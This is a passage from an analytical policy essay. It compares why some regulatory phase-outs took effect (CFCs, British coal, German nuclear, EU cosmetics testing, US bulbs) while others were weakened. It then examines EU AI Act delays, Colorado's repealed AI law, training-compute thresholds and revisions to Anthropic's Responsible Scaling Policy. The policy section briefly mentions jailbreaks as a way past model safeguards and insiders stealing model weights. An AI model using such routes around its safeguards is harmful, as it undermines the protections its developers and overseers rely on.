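The European Commission considered delaying the ban by seven years, which would have put it 22 years behind its first deadline, or allowing exemptions for valuable new ingredients, but did neither. Its *Communication on the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) argues that lawmakers had knowingly set a date without waiting for alternatives to animal testing, and that moving the date would weaken the incentive to develop them. As evidence, it cites 13 new methods validated in 2003–2009, compared with 6 in 1998–2002. That is a rise from 1.2 to 1.9 per year, but some of the later methods must have come from research that began under the old law.

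The industry's warnings were also less persuasive because the first stage of the ban had started in 2009 without full replacements for tests of eye irritation, acute poisoning and genetic damage, and the Commission knew of no product that authorities had withdrawn as a result.

The ban disrupted companies less than the lack of alternatives to animal tests would suggest. They could keep relying on animal data from before the deadline, so their existing products were mostly unaffected. The impact assessment estimated that a large manufacturer introducing 80 new ingredients a year might lose 8 of them, those no industry had used before, and another 21 to 36 in the worst case. Most cosmetic ingredients are also used in products such as medicines, food and detergents, and the Commission held that companies could use data from animal tests required by other laws.

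Compliance seems to have been good, although this judgement depends on national inspectors noticing violations. The European Parliament (2019), summarising a later Commission report, mentions one country that found three breaches among hundreds of checks. But the exception for other laws has proved important. In November 2023 the General Court (2023) ruled against Symrise, a German company that had challenged an order to test a sunscreen ingredient on animals under EU chemicals law. The ruling covered two ingredients used only in cosmetics, according to Wray (2023), in *Animal testing*, and campaigners said it made the cosmetics bans "virtually meaningless". That is an exaggeration, since the bans still stop tests done purely to satisfy cosmetics law, but other legislation does partly bypass them.

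On June 1, 2026, the Commission published a plan to phase out animal tests in chemical safety generally. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to phase out animal testing in chemical assessments* reports that the EU used over 15 million animals in legally required tests between 2015 and 2023, 40% of them for chemical safety. That 40% is more than 650,000 animals a year, whereas the 2013 cosmetics deadline was expected to spare at most 27,000 a year.

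### The Montreal Protocol

Governments rarely tighten a limit before it has fully taken effect, but they did so twice with CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption from its 1986 level by 1998. They agreed in London in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 to end it by 1996. By 2011 the treaty's members had cut their total consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98%, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012), and most had met most of their goals well ahead of schedule.

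The prospect of regulation helped to create the substitutes usually credited with making the CFC phase-out possible. For many uses, they were not ready in 1987. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when American regulation began to seem unlikely. It resumed in 1986 as an international agreement came closer, and in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. In the preparation game, too, a firm invests only if it expects enforcement. Large chemical companies also stood to profit, because they could sell the replacements at higher prices.

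The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop importing goods that contained them, such as refrigerators, which are listed in an annex. A country that refused to join would therefore have lost export markets, so producers had less reason to fear foreign competitors with no limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the transition.

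The Protocol also requires experts to review the science and technology at least every four years. Members can then vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the vote binds every member without separate ratification. This procedure mattered because the evidence of ozone loss kept getting worse. By 1988 scientists had shown that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone was also thinning over populated regions. The tighter limits of 1990 and 1992 look like a real response to this evidence.

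They were more lenient with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries were due to stop most uses in 2005, after cuts of 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003. But a country could request a "critical-use" exemption if growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. It had been allowed 30% in each of the two years before the phase-out, so its limit was looser for a year or two after the ban took effect than just before.

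The exemptions could have become permanent, as some suspensions of budget rules nearly did. Instead the American total fell to under 1% of the 1991 level by 2016. Each exemption expired, and a country that wanted another had to justify it to a technical committee and win the agreement of the other members. Growers meanwhile switched to other fumigants and methods. (The treaty never restricted the use of methyl bromide to treat goods for pests before shipping, which continues.)

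Monitoring has helped to keep the CFC ban in force. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Few of the other restrictions in this comparison have a check that works without violators' cooperation.

### British coal power

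In November 2015 the British government said it would close the country's coal power stations by 2025. In 2020 it said it would bring the date forward to October 1, 2024. The last station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on September 30, 2024.

The deadline itself caused only a small part of Britain's move away from coal. Argus Media's *UK's last coal-fired power plant Ratcliffe shuts* (2024) reports that coal's share of British electricity fell from 39% in 2012 to 2% in 2020. A carbon tax on power stations, on top of the EU's carbon price, had made gas cheaper to burn than coal. European pollution rules had closed several old plants, and wind farms were taking a growing share of the market. Ministers were therefore giving up very little when they brought the deadline forward.

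Russia's invasion of Ukraine still tested the plan. In 2022 the government paid the owners of several coal units, including some that had been about to close, to keep them available through the winter. It was able to keep the 2024 deadline because so little coal capacity was left. Ratcliffe generated 32% more electricity in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, so the deadline may have closed a plant that could have carried on for a while, although the owner may just have been using up its coal.

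*Last UK coal power station closes* (Brinded, 2024) reports that Ratcliffe had 170 remaining employees, many of whom stayed on to dismantle it. British coal miners would once have fought the phase-out fiercely, but the country's last deep coal mine closed in December 2015, a month after the government announced the policy.

### German nuclear power

Germany's nuclear exit was much less orderly. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that let each reactor generate a fixed amount of electricity before it had to close. Owners could delay a reactor's closure by running it less or by transferring some of another reactor's allowance to it. In December 2010 Angela Merkel's government, which included neither of the parties that had passed the law, raised the allowances enough for the reactors to run about twelve more years on average.

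The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened three months later. Merkel's government shut the oldest reactors within days, and in August 2011 it cancelled the extra allowances. It also gave every remaining reactor its own closing date, according to Germany's nuclear waste regulator, BASE. Eight of the 17 reactors closed for good that year and six more by the end of 2021, leaving three due to close in December 2022.

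With Russian gas supplies cut off, Germany's coalition argued for months about whether to keep the last three nuclear reactors running. In October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by letting them run until April 15, 2023, at the latest. They closed on that day. A YouGov poll cited by Modern Power Systems found that, just before the closure, about two-thirds of Germans opposed it and 26% supported it. Bavaria asked to keep operating reactors itself, but the government refused.

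Belgium, by contrast, extended two reactors by ten years during the same crisis. It had more electricity at stake. Nuclear plants supplied about half of Belgium's power in 2021, whereas Germany's last three reactors supplied about 6% of its power in 2022. The German companies had also planned for closure and had not ordered new fuel. But Engie had prepared to close its Belgian reactors too, so an owner's preparations do not guarantee that a closure will go ahead.

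The final delay was brief and ended when the government said it would. Over the whole period, however, the restriction was weakened, restored and slightly delayed. Anyone who assessed it in January 2011 would have counted it as a failure.

### American light bulbs

A restriction can also take effect after officials appear to have cancelled it. In 2007 Congress passed efficiency standards for light bulbs that took effect between 2012 and 2014. It also told the Energy Department to consider stricter ones by 2017. If the department failed to finish on time, or its rules saved too little energy, a minimum of 45 lumens of light per watt would automatically apply from January 2020. Ordinary incandescent bulbs give about 15, so the minimum would end most of their sales.

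In late 2011, after the bulbs had become a symbol of government interference, Congress barred the department from spending money to enforce the first standards, and it renewed the ban for years. Most manufacturers complied anyway because they had already changed their production lines. The ban also delayed the department's work on the stricter rules, which it did not complete by 2017.

The automatic minimum should then have applied. But in 2019 the Trump administration argued that its conditions had not been met, and withdrew a broader definition of the bulbs covered. The Biden administration reversed both decisions in 2022, and full enforcement began in August 2023, three and a half years late.

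Turnover in administrations explains the politics well, because each new one undid the last one's decision, but it doesn't explain why the eventual ban caused so little fuss. An LED bulb that could replace a standard 60-watt one cost around $40 in 2011 and a few dollars or less by 2023. Most buyers had already switched to LEDs when the ban took effect, so it was much easier to keep than Congress could have known in 2007.

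The restriction may still be reversed. In February 2025 President Trump called for a return to earlier bulb standards. The law bars the Energy Department from weakening an efficiency standard once it is in place, so a lasting reversal would probably require an act of Congress. In 2024 the department adopted a stricter minimum of 120 lumens per watt, which is due to take effect in July 2028.

### Comparing the two groups

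The table compares these five cases with the eight weakened ones and the first cosmetics ban. Its entries describe conditions around the time of the decisive test, such as the final deadline or the first move to weaken the rule. "Earlier steps" means milder requirements that were already in force.

| Restriction | Substitute ready | Where the cost fell | Firms had invested | Rivals in the same market bound | Earlier steps in force | Who could grant a delay | Trigger |
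|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Took effect** | | | | | | | |
| CFCs | Yes, for most uses | One industry | Most | Yes | Yes | Treaty members | Fixed date |
| British coal | Yes | One industry | Most | Yes | Yes | Ministers | Fixed date |
| German nuclear (2011 law) | Yes | One industry | Most | Yes | Yes | Parliament | Fixed dates |
| Cosmetics (2003 law) | Partly | One industry | Some | Yes | Yes | Parliament and governments | Fixed date |
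| US light bulbs | Yes | Makers and buyers | Most | Yes | Yes | Energy Department or Congress | Disputed |
| **Weakened** | | | | | | | |
| Cosmetics (1993 law) | No | One industry | Few | Yes | No | Commission and a committee | Date that depended on progress |
| Scotland's 2030 target | No | Widely spread | Some | No | Yes, often missed | Parliament | Fixed date |
| UK petrol cars | Yes | Makers and buyers | Some | Yes | No | Ministers | Fixed date |
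| EU 2035 car rule | Partly | Makers and buyers | Some | Yes | Yes | Parliament and governments | Fixed date |
| EU deforestation law | Yes | Widely spread | Some | Yes | No | Parliament and governments | Fixed date |
| Belgian nuclear | No | One industry | Most | Yes | No | Parliament | Fixed dates |
| New Zealand tobacco | Partly | Sellers and buyers | Few | Yes | No | Parliament | Fixed date |
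| US car standards | Partly | One industry | Some | Yes | Yes | EPA, then Congress | Fixed date |
| California electric cars | No | One industry | Few | Large makers only | No | State regulator | Fixed date |

The clearest difference between the two groups is whether earlier steps came before the final restriction. They did for all five restrictions that took effect, but for only three of the nine that governments weakened. Gradual steps can leave so little for the final one to do that it is hardly worth opposing, as happened with German reactors and British coal. But survival may itself explain part of the pattern, because a restriction that lasts longer has more time for its early steps to take effect. New Zealand, for example, had planned earlier steps, but its parliament repealed them along with the ban.

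A ready substitute also existed for four of the five restrictions that took effect, compared with two of the nine that did not. The 2003 cosmetics law is the exception, but a company without a substitute for an animal test could still sell its existing shampoo. A carmaker in 1996 had no comparable way to meet California's quota. The important factor seems to be whether firms can stay in business while obeying the rule. Investment follows much the same pattern, since firms tend to invest once they have a workable option.

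Nearly all these rules applied to every seller in the market, so whether a rule binds rivals doesn't distinguish the phase-outs that took effect from those that did not. Binding rivals may still be necessary, but the table includes too few cases in which competitors were free to ignore the rule for us to tell. It also doesn't matter much whether the cost falls on one industry. The CFC, coal, nuclear and cosmetics rules all took effect even though the losses were concentrated, which is supposed to produce the most effective lobbying. Some of the companies that lost out could sell the replacement, and German nuclear companies eventually received about €2.4 billion in compensation.

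Who had the power to grant a delay was crucial to the cosmetics ban, but overall it does not distinguish the phase-outs that took effect from those that did not. Only Parliament and national governments could change the date of the second cosmetics ban, and the same was true of the deforestation law. They delayed the deforestation law twice, both times at the Commission's request. The cosmetics ban took effect in 2013 partly because the Commission, which would have had to propose any delay, did not propose one.

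Nearly all the restrictions in both groups had fixed dates, so fixed dates can't explain why only some took effect. The two restrictions whose triggers changed are more suggestive. The cosmetics ban first depended on scientific progress, and the German nuclear exit on how much electricity each reactor had generated. Governments weakened both restrictions, then replaced the triggers with fixed dates, and both took effect on those dates or a few months later.

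These comparisons suggest causes but don't prove them. The cases were chosen because their outcomes were already known, and some ratings are debatable. If earlier steps made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as the one in the table would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the table has seven features, and the chance that at least one of seven unrelated features would line up that well is about 18%. Britain's car quotas began a few months after Rishi Sunak delayed the petrol ban. Counting them as an earlier step would raise those figures to about 6% and 37%.

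Even the two cosmetics bans differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Between the first ban and the second, lawmakers removed the Commission's power to delay, dropped the condition about alternatives and added earlier steps, while scientists had another decade to develop new tests. The German comparison has a similar flaw, because Germany switched to fixed dates just after Fukushima had turned much of the country against nuclear power.

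## AI laws with later start dates and compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act allows a closer comparison than the phase-outs do, because lawmakers passed all its duties together in 2024 but gave them different start dates. Some duties started on time, but an amendment postponed others six days before they were due to start.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document them, and developers of the most powerful models have extra safety duties. The heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which are used in decisions about things like hiring, exam results and loans. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. The dates below come from the law firm Cooley.

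| Duties | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Started on time |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Started on time, with enforcement powers following a year later as planned |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Started on time for new systems; existing ones got four more months |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | Moved to December 2, 2027 |
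| High-risk systems built into products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Moved to August 2, 2028 |

As with the American health taxes, the duties with short lead times took effect, while those with long lead times were postponed. But lawmakers had given the longest lead times to the duties that were hardest to prepare for, so the table can't show how much of this pattern is due to lead time and how much to difficulty.

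### A delay six days before the deadline

In July 2025, Airbus, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk duties (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025).

The Commission wanted the duties to apply once standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the national governments made those the fixed start dates, hoping to make the timetable more predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The EU had made a similar change when it rewrote its ban on animal-tested cosmetics.

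Both institutions wanted to finish before the August deadline. They reached a deal on May 7, 2026, and Parliament's committees backed it by 93 votes to 4, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reports. Parliament approved the amendment on June 16, and national governments followed on June 29. It came into force on July 27.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay in its recitals. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, it has to guess, for example, what level of accuracy is appropriate. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes the head of a trade body for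 testing companies, who said that many governments had missed an August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Until those authorities were named, nobody could approve the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems.

Critics saw the Commission's plan as deregulation. The European consumer organisation BEUC said it would benefit big technology companies almost exclusively. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

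For some products the delay will last much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its maker substantially modifies it. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have been covered under the original timetable. Now its maker can keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't substantially change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged. Companies now have a reason to launch before the new date.

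The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. General image generators fall under the ban if they can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The bans have applied since December 2, 2026, less than five months after the amendment was signed, and they cover systems already on sale. Belgium called the ban on non-consensual images a prerequisite for its support, in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Few companies are willing to lobby openly for apps that make fake nude images of real people, so this tightening is weak evidence of how lawmakers treat costlier restrictions.

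### Unready companies, lobbying or new political aims

A lack of standards and guidance best explains which duties were postponed. A company can stop social scoring without a technical standard. Developers of general-purpose models needed guidance, and they got a code of practice in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before their duties began. Makers of high-risk systems had no comparable guidance.

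However, much of the unreadiness was among officials. The Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies were slow, but according to the amendment's recitals, the Commission's specifications were late too. Officials were also late in preparing for the deforestation law.

Lobbying, at least as BEUC described it, explains the outcome less well. The largest American developers had the most to gain from a delay to the general-purpose duties, but those duties went ahead. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposal but complained that it did not raise the "outdated compute threshold" for the most powerful models. The final amendment did not raise it either. Lawmakers also rejected a Commission proposal to let companies skip registration if they judged their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules, and they cut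 two months from the proposed grace period for labelling.

But missing standards can't explain everything in the amendment. Since February 2025, companies had been required to make sure their staff understood AI well enough. That duty had started on time, but the amendment weakened it, so companies only have to take measures to support their staff. It also moved AI in machinery to a separate law and gave medium-sized companies lighter paperwork. These changes look like the result of new political aims. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten packages since February 2025 to simplify EU law, including ones on cars and the environment. I think lack of readiness determined which deadlines were vulnerable, and the new enthusiasm for simplification made postponement the obvious response.

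The new dates depend on much the same preparations as the old ones. Under the amendment, the Commission is to have the supporting measures ready "in due time" and to issue guidelines by August 2027 on how the high-risk rules fit with existing product laws. The Commission has already objected to that deadline, arguing that a rushed document might be unreliable. That may be true, but the objection could lead companies to expect another delay when they decide whether to prepare for 2028.

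### Colorado's law that never started

The Colorado AI Act of May 2024 covered mostly the same uses of AI as the EU's high-risk rules, including decisions about jobs, housing and health care. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by their AI systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC.

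Colorado's AI Act was due to start in February 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session, then moved the date to June 30, 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump criticised the law in an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement. By then Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were both contesting the law's constitutionality, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026).

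On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act's delayed start date, Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it. The weaker replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments. It keeps some requirements to tell consumers when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

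Governor Polis signed the original law, the postponement and the repeal, so turnover doesn't explain the reversal. His early reservations suggest that his preferences didn't change much either. Because the law wouldn't start for 20 months, Polis could accept it in principle and leave the argument about its content for later, which is close to what Fagan's account of delayed reforms would predict.

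Colorado also had a competition problem that the EU mostly lacks. Its law treated rivals within the state alike, but employers could leave. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business there. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the EU's delay as another sign of the worries about over-regulation that led to the repeal. The EU deal can't have contributed much to the repeal, since it came only a week before Polis signed, but the Commission's proposal had been public since November. One government's retreat can make the next one easier to defend, as happened when banks left their climate alliance.

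### Limits written in training compute

Some AI laws also contain a capability trigger, which they express as an amount of training compute. For most language models, engineers estimate this as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts during training and the tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 used in California and New York.

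In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The count includes all computation used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

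California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a firmer boundary by defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. The developer of such a model must publish a report on it before or at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

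New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above that number only if their compute had also cost more than $100 million, with an exception for some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs, which it also covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

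The 10^26 figure comes from an October 2023 executive order by President Biden, which required developers to report on models above it. Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. Biden's administration had also used the figure in an export rule that was due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days before that date, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule.

### A threshold that nobody changed

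California's compute threshold has not changed, but it misses many of the models it was written for. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. These models therefore stay below the threshold even under California's broad method of counting, which includes such training.

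This counts as "bypassed", although it requires no intent to evade the law. The US Congress deliberately used war funding to get around its own spending caps, but AI developers have good commercial reasons to train models more cheaply whatever the law says. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* × 6^−*t* after *t* years. An ability that required 10^26 operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would require about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026.

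Legislative inaction normally protects a restriction with a future start date. It also keeps the wording of a compute threshold in place, but the rule covers less and less of what legislators were worried about.

The gap in California's law is probably smaller than it appears. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, but a commenter in the same forum thread pointed out that the strongest ones could still be above 10^26. If any are, Anthropic would still need a safety framework, because SB 53's company-wide duties apply to a developer that has trained even one such model. But Anthropic wouldn't have to publish the required report for each model below that threshold, and the law wouldn't cover a company whose models were all below it. The EU's threshold is lower, so it is more likely to cover these models.

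Lowering the threshold brings in models that are no longer remarkable. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford a large training run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. CCIA wanted the EU to raise its threshold for similar reasons. A single threshold can thus cover many developers of large but ordinary models while missing the few who train efficient ones.

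Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which gives it a great advantage over tests of ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, and updating it and adding other measures as the technology changes. The EU's design is closer to this than California's. Even as a filter, the threshold depends on honest figures from developers. Outsiders overestimated how much compute the Claude models used, so they would have been more likely to believe that SB 53 covered those models.

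### Who can move the line

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. The Act lets the Commission amend the number in response to better algorithms or hardware, and the 2026 amendment kept that power. The Commission could use it to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. Parliament or the national governments can block a change within three months, or revoke the power.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would similarly have let a new state body reset the 10^26 threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis of one version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold but left out the power to reset it. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by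 January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to act.

Legislators knew the threshold might become outdated. The findings in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) say that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed. In November 2026 the state published plans for mandatory safety standards and oversight, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as strengthening the law. But new California laws normally take effect the January after they pass. If the legislature promptly adopted the department's first recommendation, the new threshold would apply from January 2028. It would already be out of date by a year and, on the sixfold estimate, by a factor of six.

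## AI companies' capability thresholds and what happened when models reached them

Lawmakers have set their thresholds in training compute, while AI companies' safety policies mostly try to measure dangerous abilities directly, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Models have now reached or neared several of the companies' thresholds, so what the companies promised can be compared with what they did.

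### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, set out the best-known case for such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. The main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model must make sure that users can't easily get that help, and must hold the model back until it has done so.

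People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a rule like this. A company that thinks the danger is remote expects to give up nothing, and one that thinks it is close has a reason to build tests and safeguards early. Fagan's carbon tax, which would start only if temperatures passed a certain level, follows the same reasoning. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary practice would show governments what to regulate, but he accepted that early thresholds would be rough and need revision.

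The weakness, as the uncertainty theory predicts, is that the first company to reach the threshold learns that it has to stop and its competitors don't have to.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic said it would pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place.

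Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at first let the company depart from its commitments only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that version 2.0 widened this exception in October 2024. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. To do so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

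Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some small breaches. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) records that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but doubling it was a bigger change than a three-day delay called for.

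Later versions changed the policy in both directions.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exit; less frequent tests; one threshold for autonomy now prompts more testing instead of stricter safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
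| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; stronger future security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular reports on overall risk; public list of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |

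In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern." That description doesn't show whether the threshold became harder or easier to reach. Anthropic (2026) lists a version 3.4 from July.

Across its revisions, Anthropic mostly loosened the rules that could stop a model and expanded its duties to publish information. The main exceptions are the thresholds it added in 2024 and early 2025. Revisions that mostly go one way look more like backsliding than a response to new information.

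### An edit eight days before stricter safeguards

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it required for models that passed its threshold for helping with weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model passed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

Version 2.2 of the policy had taken effect eight days earlier. It changed the ASL-3 security standard, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic's security had to stop. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against a skilled employee acting alone.

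Anthropic argued that the change hardly affected the risk. It said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could have stolen the weights anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

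Both may be right. The argument about insiders is reasonable, but Anthropic cited no fact that was unavailable when it wrote the standard the previous October. That counts against the edit under the test for telling revision from backsliding, although a company can notice a mistake late.

The March 2025 edit has attracted less attention than the May one but may have mattered more. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the next set of tests, for ASL-4, by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, cited this promise in reply to a critic who doubted that the policy would ever make the company pause. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, less than two months before the ASL-3 release. Its reason was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

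The ASL-3 safeguards took effect and have stayed in place. They include *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. In a research version that Anthropic described in early 2025, the classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better safeguards and that the overall burden was reasonable. So a capability trigger did work once, after Anthropic had trimmed what it required. But Anthropic could meet the remaining requirements by doing extra work on a product, without having to stop selling it.

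### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still plans to keep the ASL-3 safeguards regardless of its rivals, but security against theft by state-backed hackers, which the old policy required at higher levels, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

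Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it would delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it would delay until it matched them. The first situation may never arise, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second does not arise if even one competitor at that level has failed to contain the risk.

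Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite.

**Thresholds were ambiguous.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but those tests couldn't show that the models were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company learned about this problem by trying, but it is a weaker argument for dropping a pause, because in 2025 Anthropic had already handled an uncertain case by treating it as though the threshold had been passed. The ambiguity did more harm to Anthropic's other aim of persuading rivals and governments to act.

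Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as AI became more capable, but US policy had shifted since 2023 towards competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund reply that if regulation is the only answer, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it.

**No company could build the strongest safeguards alone.** Anthropic's announcement cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also says in the announcement that it had already recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then, but they were not.

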